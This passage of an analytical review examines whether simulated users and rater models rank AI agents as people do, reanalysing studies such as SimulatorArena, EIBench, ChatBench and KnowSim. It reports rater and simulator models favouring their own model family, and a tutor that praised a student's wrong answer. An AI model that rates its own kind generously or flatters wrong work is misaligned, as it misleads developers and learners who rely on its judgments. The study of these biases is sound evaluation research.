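In the second row, the order is right, but the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6, and detecting it would take nearly four times as many conversations. In the third row, B ranks above A, which could happen if A often finds solutions the task writers didn't think of.

The corrections by Cuadron and colleagues show how unevenly faults can affect real agents:

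| | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Shop, original | Shop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3% | 58.5% | 64.3% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5 | 45.3% | 78.9% | 77.1% | 81.4% |

GPT-5 went from last to first on the airline tasks after the corrections. With three runs of 50 tasks, chance could explain the gaps between GPT-5 and Claude both before and after the corrections. Chance is much less likely to explain why GPT-5 went from 4 points behind Qwen to 20 points ahead. The faults in the original tasks had evidently lowered GPT-5's score more than Qwen's. Wrong answer keys may not be the only cause, because the corrected version also gives the simulated customers clearer instructions, and the agents had new conversations with them. Claude and GPT-5 also changed places on the shop tasks, but they were practically tied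 after the corrections.

Rater models can also favour particular agents. In Bodhwani and colleagues' data, the rater that judged only how conversations felt gave 5.60 out of 7 to a version of Qwen3-32B that succeeded 37% of the time, and 5.56 to a version of GPT-5.4 that succeeded 77% of the time. Access to the full record didn't always prevent such errors. With that access, GPT-5.5 ranked a version of Qwen3-235B with a 59% success rate fourth out of 25, ahead of two versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that succeeded 84% and 87% of the time. Claude Opus 4.8, also acting as a rater, ranked the same Qwen agent twelfth.

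Relative to GPT-5.5's scores, Claude Opus 4.8's were also 0.75 points out of 7 higher for Claude agents than for other agents. Bodhwani and colleagues attribute this to Claude Opus 4.8 favoring its own model family, but the figure would be the same if GPT-5.5 scored Claude agents too low. Either way, at least one of the two raters would give a biased comparison of a Claude agent with a GPT agent.

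When the rater models and the reward rank the best agents differently, it is hard to tell which is wrong. Cuadron and colleagues found that τ²-bench had inherited the faulty airline and shop tasks. If their ceilings apply to the mix of tasks that Bodhwani and colleagues used, an agent that did everything right would score about 85%. The three best agents scored between 84% and 87%, so the rater models may have correctly ordered some of the close pairs they were counted as getting wrong.

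## Studies that rank several agents by ratings from people and from simulators

Rescoring the same conversations can show that a ranking is fragile, but to learn whether people would rank the agents the same way, researchers need both people and simulators to talk to each agent. Few studies have done this, and the early ones compared chatbots that recommend films.

### Film recommenders

Zhang and Balog (2020), in *Evaluating Conversational Recommender Systems via User Simulation*, stated the goal as a formal condition. Let M(S, U) be the performance of system S with real users, and M(S, U*) its performance with simulated ones. For any two systems:

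if M(S₁, U) < M(S₂, U), then M(S₁, U*) < M(S₂, U*)

This criterion requires simulators to rank all the agents in the same order as people do. The study tested it on three film chatbots, A, B and C. Crowd workers chatted with each bot until it suggested a film they liked, which gave 25 successful conversations per bot. Each simulator worked through a list of things to do, such as naming a genre or asking for a similar film, and filled in ready-made sentences without using a large language model. Its tastes came from a real person's film ratings.

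On the first measure, each bot started with up to 20 points, or fewer if it lacked certain features, and lost one point for every turn the user took. With human users, the bots ranked A, B, C, and all three simulators produced the same order. The second measure was the share of turns on which the bot responded appropriately. With human users, the order was B (86%), A (83%), C (73%). Two simulators produced the same order, but the third put A ahead of B.

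This was a promising start, but the evidence is weak. A random ranking of three bots would be correct one time in six. A bot loses the same points for missing features whether it is talking to a person or a simulator, so agreement on the first measure mostly shows that the simulated conversations had roughly the right relative lengths. The researchers had also fitted the simulators' behaviour to human conversations with the same three bots. Neither measure was a user's own rating, so we don't know which of the two rankings users would have agreed with.

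In *Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems*, Bernard and Balog (2025) tested nine film recommenders with both people and simulators. People held 467 conversations, about 50 per system, and reported whether they were satisfied or frustrated. A simulator based on a language model, Mistral NeMo, held 200 conversations with each system. An updated version of the older list-based kind of simulator did the same, except with one system where the simulator crashed. Bernard and Balog scored the simulated conversations by dividing the number of recommendations the simulated user accepted by the length of the conversation.

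The language-model simulator's ranking had a Kendall's tau of 0.37 with the satisfaction ranking, compared with 0.14 for the list-based simulator's. The list-based simulator gave its highest score to the system people liked least, which satisfied under 2% of them.

The score itself caused some of the disagreement, but the simulated users caused most of it. When Bernard and Balog calculated the score from the human conversations, its tau with satisfaction was 0.78. When they used conversations with the language-model simulator instead, tau fell to 0.37.

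In the published scores behind that 0.37, the simulator put 24 of the 36 pairs of systems in the right order and 11 in the wrong order, with one tie. Two of the nine systems were versions of a recommender that uses ChatGPT, and both people and the simulator placed them far ahead of the rest. Pairs that include at least one of those two account for 15 of the 24 correct pairs. Among the other seven systems, the simulator got nine pairs right and 11 wrong, which is no better than guessing. Small samples make the human order of the weakest systems unreliable, but the simulator also made at least one clear mistake. People ranked BARCOR third, with 30% of them satisfied, and the simulator ranked it eighth.

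Bernard and Balog conclude that the simulator is a viable way to compare versions of the same system, as developers often do, even if it does poorly with a diverse set of systems. But the nine systems include four pairs of versions that differ only in their training data, and the published scores put only two of those pairs in the same order as users did. The other two pairs had tiny differences in score, so this is weak evidence for or against that conclusion.

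*AutoSim* (2026) reports closer agreement, but with professional assessors rather than users. It ranked 14 conversational search systems and compared the result with a ranking by NIST, the US standards institute, which runs evaluations of search technology. Tau was 0.65, so about 82% of pairs were in the same order. The paper attributes the agreement to language models' ability to judge whether a search result is relevant. On a second collection, where the simulator had no persona, tau was still 0.56. This supports using a model in place of a professional assessor, but users may care about other things when they read the answers.

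### Tutoring and document writing

Dou and colleagues built the benchmark SimulatorArena, the best-known attempt to validate simulators for general chat assistants. They collected 909 conversations between 107 people and nine agents, all models from 2024. In 450 conversations, the agent tutored someone through a maths problem they chose. In the other 459, it helped someone write an email, a blog post or a creative piece, after the writer had answered at least six questions about what the text should contain. People then rated the conversation from 1 to 10, and writers also rated the document.

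GPT-4o then simulated each of these people on the same task with the same agent, and a second copy of GPT-4o rated the conversation. The baseline simulator was given the task and reasoned before each message. Other versions also received a user profile. The best profile for tutoring described only how the person interacted, while the best for documents also covered preferences and writing style.

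With these profiles, Spearman's correlation between human and simulated ratings rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. These headline results are correlations across 27 group averages, not across the nine agents. The researchers formed the groups by splitting each agent's conversations by the problem's difficulty or the type of document. They say this reduces noise from single conversations and gives a finer view than one score per agent. But correlations across such groups partly reflect differences between tasks.

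An appendix gives the correlations across agents. The numbers of correct pairs follow from its values of Kendall's tau:

| | Tutoring, baseline | Tutoring, with profile | Documents, baseline | Documents, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman, 27 groups | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Spearman, nine agents | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Pearson, nine agents | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
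| Pairs in the right order, of 36 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 23 |

For tutoring, the profile raised the correlation across groups from 0.61 to 0.77 but made the ranking of the agents slightly worse, with three more of the 36 pairs in the wrong order. That difference could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that profiles do harm, but the higher correlation is no evidence of a better ranking. The baseline ranking was already nearly perfect. This is encouraging for simulators, although the agents were fairly easy to tell apart, with people's average ratings ranging from 5.6 to 8.4.

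The results for documents are harder to interpret. People gave seven of the nine agents almost the same average rating for the conversation, between 8.45 and 8.82. The exceptions were two small models from Microsoft, Phi-3 small at 7.45 and Phi-3 medium at 5.92. Pearson's correlation depends on the size of the gaps between ratings, so a simulator that rates those two models well below the others can score above 0.9 however it orders the other seven. Spearman's correlation, which uses only the rank order, was only 0.37.

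If the simulator with profiles placed the Phi-3 models last, in the same order as people did, all the disagreement lies among the other seven. Their squared rank differences then add up to 76, and their correlation is:

1 − 6 × 76 / (7 × 48) = −0.36

People's ratings did not reliably rank the seven agents, so this result doesn't show that the simulator ranks good writing assistants backwards. When two people worked on the same topic with the same agent, their ratings differed by more than one point in 42% of pairs, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.3 for a single rating. With 51 conversations per agent, two averages would have to differ by about 0.5 before chance became an unlikely explanation, and the largest gap among the seven is 0.37.

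Profiles look much better on the ratings of the finished documents, where Spearman's correlation across the nine agents rose from 0.57 to 0.90. But the same seven agents were again nearly tied, with ratings between 8.20 and 8.53. Such close agreement on such small differences is surprising, and the way the researchers made the profiles may help explain it.

### Profiles from the conversations being matched

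GPT-4o wrote each profile from the human conversation that the simulator would then imitate. For tutoring, it classified each concept as one the student knew well, partly understood or struggled with. For documents, it noted preferences such as tone and formality. The style attributes included how the person expressed confusion, frustration or enthusiasm.

Some details in a user profile describe the person, but others may describe how the person reacted to the agent. Suppose a bad tutor confuses a student, who becomes curt and asks for the same explanation three times. The profile then describes a frustrated user who often seeks clarification, and the simulated user acts that way with the same tutor. The conversation goes badly, so the rater model gives it a low score. The simulated rating matches the human one partly because the profile already includes the effects of the original conversation.

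People also chose their own tasks, so the agents faced different people with different problems. The simulator repeated the same topics with imitations of the same people, so an agent that happened to get generous raters or easy topics could get high simulated ratings for the same reason. This would raise the correlation, even between agents that are really tied, without helping to predict how new users would rate them. The researchers adjusted the ratings for how generous each person was, but this can't remove all of the effect.

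A developer with a new agent has no human conversations with that agent from which to build user profiles, so a fairer test would take each person's profile from a conversation with a different agent. In defence of the study's design, a simulator needs to know something about its user, and the human conversation is a natural place to learn it. The baseline also shows that profiles weren't necessary for ranking the tutors.

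Dou and colleagues also used their best simulators to score 18 agents on the same tasks with the same fixed set of profiles, so no agent had profiles made from its own conversations alone. Seven of the original nine agents can be compared across the two sets of results. For tutoring, the simulators' scores put these seven in the same order as people's ratings: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Mistral Large 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3 medium. The comparison leaves out Llama 3.1 70B and Phi-3 small, either of which could have broken the match, and it uses a later version of GPT-4o. Still, it suggests that the good result for tutoring didn't depend on where the profiles came from.

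For documents, Phi-3 medium again came last. Of the other six models, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rating from people and the lowest from simulators, but the human ratings were too close together for this to count as a clear error.

The rater model also accounts for some of the disagreement. When it read the human conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 across the 27 tutoring groups and 0.89 across the document groups. With simulated conversations, the correlations fell to 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents. The drop was larger for documents, where the person has to supply the content and the preferences. Naous and colleagues also compared their simulators' ratings with these human ratings, but across single conversations, not agents.

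### The same people with every agent

A cleaner design has each person try all the agents. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) did this with 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots for an earlier study. The four agents were an ordinary Llama model, a version trained on everyone's earlier ratings, a version that also adapted to each individual's ratings, and a version that read a description of the user. For each of four kinds of topic, participants talked to all four agents side by side, without knowing which was which, and ranked them.

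GPT-4o then played each participant, using their background and their description of what they wanted from an AI. It held its own conversations with the four agents and ranked them. Its overall order matched the human one, with the individually trained version first, followed by the version trained on everyone's ratings, the ordinary model, and the one with the description. When GPT-4o instead ranked the agents from the human transcripts, it swapped the top two. The swap hardly counts as an error, because people rated those two only 1.5 points apart on a 100-point scale.

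However, GPT-4o was poor at predicting individual verdicts. After its own conversations, it picked the person's favourite 32% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The average tau between its ranking and the person's was 0.11, meaning about 56% of pairs were in the right order. The tau between a person's own ranking and their own ratings was 0.57. Over 1,855 comparisons, GPT-4o's weak agreement with individuals was still enough to produce the right overall order.

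A random ranking of four agents would match people's ranking one time in 24, so this is better evidence than the early film study. But reply length could explain much of the agreement. First replies averaged 262 characters for the agent with the description, 306 for the ordinary model and 355 for the two trained versions. Agents with longer replies also ranked higher, apart from the near-tie at the top. People and simulators favoured longer replies to a similar degree, so a simulator could have recovered most of the order from length alone.

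Kirk and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's rankings depended much more than people's on where an agent appeared on the screen. Because they had shuffled the positions, this made individual rankings less accurate but didn't favour any agent. If a developer always listed the new version first, the same effect could bias the comparison.

### Emotional conversations with 15 agents

The largest comparison, *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 agents in 213 scenarios where the agent talks with someone upset, demanding or guarded. In one, a customer demands a refund after the deadline. In another, the agent plays a partner who forgot an anniversary.

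The simulator rates the user's negative emotion and relationship with the agent from 0 to 100 and updates both numbers after every reply. Each scenario specifies a starting point, a realistic good outcome and a clear failure. If negative emotion starts at 80 and a good outcome is 40, a conversation that ends at 60 has gone halfway and scores +0.5 for emotion. If failure is 100, a conversation that ends at 90 scores −0.5. The benchmark combines the emotion and relationship scores, which are multiplied by 100 in the published results.

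For the human ranking, 42 people played the same users. Each of them talked to two anonymous agents in parallel and chose the one that handled the situation better. The researchers converted the results of 4,416 such comparisons into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. They had selected the 42 participants partly because their judgments in a trial usually matched those of experts. The researchers also told participants to consider the scenario's goal, such as holding firm on the refund, as well as how they felt, so the ranking doesn't only reflect who felt helped.

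Two models took turns as the simulator. Spearman's correlation with the human ranking was 0.82 for Qwen3-Max and 0.70 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, in each case after removing the simulator's own model from the list. These look like strong results for a subtle kind of conversation, but most of the agreement came from the weaker agents. The table works out the correlation for Qwen3-Max, first for all 14 remaining agents and then for the eight it ranked highest, with d the difference between the two ranks:

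| | Simulator's rank | People's rank among 14 | d² | People's rank among these 8 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 4 | 9 | 25 | 8 | 16 |
| GLM-5.1 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 | 2 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 8 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 9 |
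| The other six agents | 9–14 | 8–14 | 7 | | |
| Total | | | 84 | | 68 |

For all 14 agents:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 84 / (14 × 195) = 0.82

For the top eight:

ρ = 1 − 6 × 68 / (8 × 63) = 0.19

The simulator could tell strong agents from weak ones but couldn't order the strong ones. It got 14 of the 28 pairs among its top eight agents wrong, which is no better than chance, but only three of the other 63.

The 0.19 correlation is uncertain. With eight agents, its 95% interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, and the correlation changes with the number of top agents included. It is 0.54 for the simulator's top six, 0.11 for its top seven and 0.53 for its top ten. For the eight agents that people rated highest, it is 0.48. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 0.45 among its own top eight. All of these correlations are well below the published ones, but they don't support a precise estimate of how poorly the simulators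 rank the top agents.

Chance in the human contests doesn't explain all the mistakes either. Each agent took part in nearly 600 contests on average, so the standard error of the difference between two Elo ratings is roughly 20 points. Eight of the 14 reversed pairs were more than 40 points apart, or about two standard errors. In the worst case, Gemini 3 Flash had an Elo rating of 1606 and Kimi K2.6 had 1478, which means people would choose Gemini in about 68% of contests, but the simulator scored Kimi higher, by 19.8 to 17.2.

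Zhu and colleagues read some of the conversations to find out why these agents changed rank. The two Gemini models, which people ranked first and second, often spoke as if they and the user were on the same side, for example by suggesting that they work out the problem together. Claude spoke more like an outside helper. Kimi sometimes included its inner monologue in a reply, which several people found unnatural. The researchers suggest that the simulators give such cues too little weight.

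This is plausible, but they didn't test it, for example by removing the monologue and rerunning the contests. Another possible reason is that people compared two agents side by side, while the simulator interacted with one at a time. Differences in manner may be easier to notice in a direct comparison.

The two simulators correlated at 0.93 with each other, more strongly than either did with people. Both placed Gemini 3 Flash far too low and Kimi too high, so a developer who checked one simulator against the other would not have found either error.

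### Simulators that favour their own model

Both simulators ranked their own model much higher than the other simulator or people did:

| | Rank with Qwen3-Max | Rank with DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Rank with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 3 | 11 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 10 | 2 | 9 |

In the published scores, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3-Max each gained roughly seven or eight points, relative to the other 13 agents, when the same model was also the simulator. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator instead of Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's own score was 8.9 points higher and Qwen3-Max's was 5.8 points lower, while the other agents scored 1.3 points higher on average. Only about eight points separated the first and eighth agents in the table of ranks, so an advantage of this size could move a mid-ranked agent to the top.

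Two cases don't prove a general rule, and a model can do unusually well with a particular simulator for reasons other than a shared developer. MiniMax-M2.5 scored 9.2 points higher with DeepSeek-V4-Pro than with Qwen3-Max, although MiniMax and DeepSeek are different companies. The advantage also didn't extend to the whole Qwen family, since Qwen3.6-Max-Preview, a close relative of Qwen3-Max, scored two points lower with the Qwen simulator than with the DeepSeek one.

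In this benchmark the simulator both plays the user and rates the agents, so the advantage could come from either role. A model may respond better to its own style of comfort when it plays the user, or it may just rate that style generously. Dou and colleagues tested only the rating. They had five models rate human conversations and found no sign that any of them favoured its own assistant. GPT-4o rated itself highest as a tutor, but three other raters and the human students also rated it highest. They didn't test GPT-4o playing the user, so it could still favour itself in that role. The results of Kirk and colleagues avoid this problem because their simulator was GPT-4o and all four agents were Llama models.

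Training an agent on a simulator can produce a similar advantage. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the weakest of their 15 agents, in conversations with the Qwen3-Max simulator. Its score with that simulator rose from −22.4 to +22.4, which would rank it second. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the simulator, it scored +16.6, which would rank it about tenth. The agent also did better on two outside benchmarks, so it had clearly improved, but Qwen3-Max's scores overstated its rise in the ranking. The human contests included only the original 15 agents, so they don't show where people would rank the trained version.

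A developer can avoid the most obvious bias by not using any candidate, or any model that helped to train one, as the simulator. A study that reports a correlation can also drop the simulator's own model from the comparison, as Zhu and colleagues did. But if a company uses its own model as the simulator, dropping it means the company can't learn whether that model is the best.

### No human ranking for hidden preferences

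None of these studies focuses on whether an agent can discover what a user wants. A brief search found no hidden-preference benchmark that also reports how people rank the same agents, though one may exist.

The makers of these benchmarks have instead checked that the simulator follows its instructions. Ning and colleagues read every answer their simulator gave to four of the agents. In 96.6% of cases, the answer stuck to the user's profile or the task's hidden details and gave exactly what the agent had asked for, and nothing more. This check is useful because a simulator that leaks or invents preferences would make the scores meaningless. But a real person might well volunteer the time of a dinner reservation when the agent asks about the number of guests. That would count as a fault in the simulator, even though an agent that asks few questions would do better with such a person.

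*Why Bother Me Again?* checked its simulator for leaks too, and found none. It also compared two ratings of the same replies, one that the simulator gave in character and one that followed the same rubric for every user. The in-character rating was lower for 11% of replies with one simulated user and 21.5% with another. An agent's average rating therefore depends on which temperaments the benchmark includes, and setting that mix would require human data.

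The closest human evidence comes from the document-writing task in SimulatorArena, where the agent had to learn each writer's preferences about tone, formality and content during the conversation. But people rated seven of the nine agents almost the same on this task, so the results can't show whether simulators rank agents correctly on this ability. A better test would use agents that differ clearly in how well they discover preferences, and have people bring their own tasks and judge the agents on them.

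## Studies that measure what people learn or decide, not how they rate the agent

The student whose tutor congratulated them on a total of 165 passes rated the conversation 10 out of 10 but left with the wrong answer. A test afterwards would have exposed the mistake. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measure outcomes that a pleasant but useless conversation can't improve: whether a person answers an exam question correctly, chooses the right medical service, or scores higher on a test than before.

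The outcomes don't all favour the same agents. An agent can help someone answer a question by giving them the answer, but that may not help them solve the next one. A tutor that withholds answers could therefore rank low on correct decisions and high on learning.

### Exam questions with a chatbot at hand

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, took 396 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. Paid participants answered some questions alone and others with the help of GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, and earned 10 cents for each correct answer. Each model also answered every question 50 times without a person. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, using the results of people who went straight to the chatbot:

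| | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with people | Llama alone | Llama with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 99 | 92 | 88 | 86 |
| High-school maths | 85 | 70 | 64 | 62 |
| College maths | 73 | 52 | 41 | 46 |
| Physics | 97 | 84 | 62 | 67 |
| Moral scenarios | 72 | 79 | 49 | 72 |

GPT-4o's average lead fell from 25 points when the models were tested alone to 9 when people used them, and to 5 among people who had first tried each question on their own. GPT-4o still came first in all five subjects, so testing the models alone gave the right order but greatly exaggerated the gap. The size of that gap could determine whether a developer pays for a much larger model.

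GPT-4o's lead over Llama shrank because people caught some of Llama's mistakes and often gave GPT-4o an incomplete or ambiguous version of the question. Chang and colleagues looked at conversations in which people got a question wrong with GPT-4o's help, even though GPT-4o always got that question right alone. GPT-4o had given the right answer in only 36% of those conversations. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting to imitate someone with a question in their head, so GPT-4o's accuracy would probably have fallen less with people who could paste the question in.

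They then had GPT-4o play the participant. One version had only instructions, while the other had also trained on the human conversations about 60% of the questions. They tested both on the remaining questions, and checked how well each method predicted people's accuracy on each question:

| | GPT-4o as agent: correlation | Average error (points) | Llama as agent: correlation | Average error (points) |
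|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent tested alone | 0.49 | 20 | 0.61 | 20 |
| Untrained simulator | 0.41 | 19 | 0.39 | 23 |
| Trained simulator | 0.63 | 15 | 0.65 | 17 |

The untrained simulator made too few human mistakes and overestimated people's accuracy. Its correlations were lower than those from testing the agent alone, so adding a simulated user doesn't automatically make a test more realistic. Training reduced the simulator's error by about a quarter. For Llama, though, the trained simulator's correlation was only slightly higher than the one from testing the agent alone.

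These correlations are across questions, so they don't show how well the simulator would rank agents. The simulator had also trained on conversations with the same two agents it was tested on. A developer would want to use it on a new agent, which may prompt different behaviour from people. *StudentSim* (2026) describes a more ambitious version, which trains a separate simulator on each real learner's data and uses it to reward an AI tutor during the tutor's training.

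### Choosing between self-care and an ambulance

In a medical experiment, a smaller gap between models disappeared. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a health website. Each participant read one or two of ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache. They chose one of five responses, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the correct answers beforehand.

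| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 340 | 343 | 314 |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned a relevant condition to the participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant conditions named per response by participants (95% interval) | 0.42–0.54 | 0.39–0.50 | 0.34–0.43 |

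The 301 people in the control group named more relevant conditions per response than any of the chatbot groups, which averaged 0.55 to 0.67. The control group chose the right service about as often as the others, and 43.0% of choices across all four groups were correct. GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 when tested alone therefore didn't carry over to people's choices.

The order of the models also changed from one stage to the next. Llama 3 was best at naming a relevant condition on its own, Command R+ mentioned one to participants most often, and participants using GPT-4o named one most often in their final answers. Some of these differences could be due to chance, but participants clearly didn't always include a correct suggestion in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants' final lists were 38.7%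 relevant, so people were only slightly better at picking the good suggestions than if they had chosen at random.

Participants also left necessary information out of their first message in 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read. Two people described the same dangerous headache to GPT-4o in similar words, but only one mentioned that it had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. A doctor would ask how the headache started. The models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking such questions.

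Participants who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models for medical purposes, even though their choices were no better and they named fewer relevant conditions. The survey asked about language models in general, so participants were not rating their own conversations. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) describes a small study in which laypeople tended to find ChatGPT's answers harder to understand when physicians scored them higher for accuracy and completeness. An agent that people find easy to follow may therefore not be the one that gives the best medical advice.

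### Simulated patients and real ones

Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants, running each combination of scenario and model ten times. The simulated participants chose the right service 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. In any group of real people using the chatbots, no more than 44.2% chose the right service and no more than 34.5% named a relevant condition.

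The researchers also checked whether real participants did better in the scenarios where simulated ones did. For each model, they fitted a line through the ten scenarios. A slope of 0.33 means that a 10-point rise in simulated accuracy went with a 3.3-point rise in human accuracy. The correlations below follow from the published slopes, if their margins are 95% intervals like the others in the paper:

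| | Slope, right service | Implied correlation | Slope, relevant condition | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.7 | −0.01 ± 0.34 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.6 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.4 |
| Command R+ | 0.20 ± 0.38 | 0.4 | −0.01 ± 0.51 | 0.0 |

Bean and colleagues call the simulated choices of service only weakly predictive, but the slopes make them look worse than they were. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, the simulated participants were either always right or always wrong about the service. If a simulator scored 0% in every scenario where people scored 25%, and 100% in every scenario where they scored 60%, it would separate hard scenarios from easy ones perfectly, but the slope of people's scores against simulated scores would be only 0.35.

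The simulator therefore seems to have partly predicted which scenarios would lead people to the wrong service, though ten scenarios are too few to be sure. It did not predict when people would name a relevant condition. Its success rates were badly calibrated in both cases.

The study is weaker evidence about ranking because people chose the right service about equally often with all three models, so there was no clear human order for a simulator to reproduce. At best, a simulator could have shown that the three were nearly tied.

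### A simulated learner that can be overloaded

Neither study ranks agents by how much people learn. A language model playing a beginner can act confused, but it already knows the subject, so testing it after a lesson would show little about the teaching. *KNOWSIM* (Lee, Jin and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping a separate record of what the simulated user knows.

For each question, a language model breaks a reference answer into about 10 to 30 concepts and marks which ones a person must understand before others. A probability puzzle about lamps has 14 concepts. The simulated user's knowledge of each concept is at one of four levels: unaware (0), struggling (1), partial understanding (2) or knows well (3). A novice starts out unaware of half the concepts and knows 10% of them well, while an advanced user knows 80% well.

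After each reply from the agent, a language model labels every concept as well explained, mentioned only superficially, or absent. Fixed rules then update the record:

- A good explanation raises a concept by one level, but a superficial mention can only raise it from unaware to struggling.
- The user can't get past struggling on a concept without at least partly understanding all its prerequisites, and can't know it well without knowing all of them well.
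- The user never forgets anything during the conversation.
- Too much material in one turn reduces what the user absorbs.

For the last rule, the simulator adds up a load, L. Each concept mentioned adds 1.75 if the user was unaware of it, 1.00 if struggling, 0.70 if partly understood and 0.35 if well known. The user's own attempts to reason about a concept or restate it add more. The user's capacity, τ, is 55% of the number of concepts, rounded to a whole number and never below 2. When L exceeds τ, each step up shrinks to a fraction of a level:

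η = 1 / [1 + ((L − τ)/τ)²]

The lamp puzzle gives a capacity of 8. If one reply covers eight concepts that are new to the user, the load is 14 and η is 0.64. A well-explained concept then moves up 0.64 of a level if its prerequisites allow it, and the partial progress carries over to later turns. If the user already knew all eight concepts well, the load would be only 2.8, but the user would have nothing to gain.

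Learning researchers would recognise the general ideas, but the numbers are design choices. For example, the amount a simulated user can absorb per turn roughly doubles when the language model finds twice as many concepts in the reference answer. Lee and colleagues chose this to allow for differences in how finely the model divides topics, but a real person wouldn't absorb more per turn because a topic had more parts.

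The simulator measures learning as the total number of levels gained across all concepts. It also scores overload and how well the explanations suited the user's knowledge, and a rater model grades the overall quality of the conversation.

### The check against 705 human sessions

Lee and colleagues compared the simulator with people in four arms, each with 50 to 72 participants. Two arms used difficult competition mathematics, and two used expert questions in fields such as medicine and education. In each pair, one arm compared three teaching strategies: adapting to the user's level, explaining everything fully, and asking Socratic questions. The other compared GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro.

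Every participant had one session with each of the three strategies or models, and a ten-question test beforehand sorted them into novice, intermediate and advanced. They rated each session's quality, overload and fit to their level from 1 to 10. Those in the mathematics arms also took a test before and after each session, and their learning score was:

learning = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

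The researchers compared pairs of strategies or models within each arm and knowledge level, and checked whether the simulator showed a difference in the same direction as people did. They counted only comparisons where the human difference reached 0.15 on Cliff's delta, which is the chance that a session with one option scores higher than a session with the other, minus the chance that it scores lower. The simulator matched the human direction in 27 of 37 comparisons in mathematics (73%) and 26 of 35 on expert questions (74%).

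An appendix also gives rank correlations between the simulated and human averages, after adjusting for differences between arms and knowledge levels:

| | Mathematics, same direction | Mathematics, correlation | Expert questions, same direction | Expert questions, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning, from tests | 75% | 0.45 | not measured | not measured |
| Rating of overall quality | 75% | 0.44 | 80% | 0.32 |
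| Rating of overload | 75% | 0.25 | 79% | 0.49 |
| Rating of fit to the user's level | 67% | 0.34 | 64% | 0.08 |

Most of the headline agreement is with ratings. The published totals imply that the 75% for measured learning comes from at most 12 contrasts, and probably from eight. Guessing would get at least six of eight right 14% of the time. The correlation of 0.45 for learning is the highest in mathematics, but its p-value is .061, just above the usual .05 threshold for statistical significance. The p-value is probably too low, because each correlation uses 18 averages in groups of three, and adjusting for the groups leaves only about 12 of them free to vary.

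The rule for counting contrasts can make the simulator's agreement look too high or too low. It dropped 54 of the 126 possible contrasts. If the simulator had got half of those right, its overall agreement would have been about 63%, which is closer to what a developer could expect without knowing in advance which differences are large. But each contrast compares only about 20 sessions with 20 others, so two equally good strategies could easily differ by 0.15 by chance. Some of the human results therefore probably favor the wrong strategy, and even a perfect simulator would have disagreed with those.

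Keeping a record of knowledge made little difference to how well the simulator predicted quality ratings. KnowSim matched people on 17 of 22 contrasts, and the best of three simpler simulators, which followed the approach of SimulatorArena, matched them on 16. The simpler simulators don't measure learning, so they can't be compared with KnowSim on the outcome it was mainly built to capture.

Agreement was highest for novices, at 23 of 25 contrasts across the two subjects. For intermediate users in mathematics it was 50%, no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues suggest that novices care mostly about understanding the material, while more knowledgeable users judge a session by other things that the simulator doesn't model.

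### People who liked the session more didn't learn more

Among the mathematics participants, quality ratings and measured learning had a correlation of −0.27, so those who rated their sessions higher tended to learn slightly less. The correlation is across participants, not agents, so it doesn't show that the agents people liked best taught them least. Part of it arises because people who already knew more gave higher ratings and had less left to learn. Within the three knowledge levels, the correlations were −0.21, −0.36 and −0.06, and only the −0.36, for intermediate participants, was statistically significant. Still, the data don't support using satisfaction ratings in place of a test.

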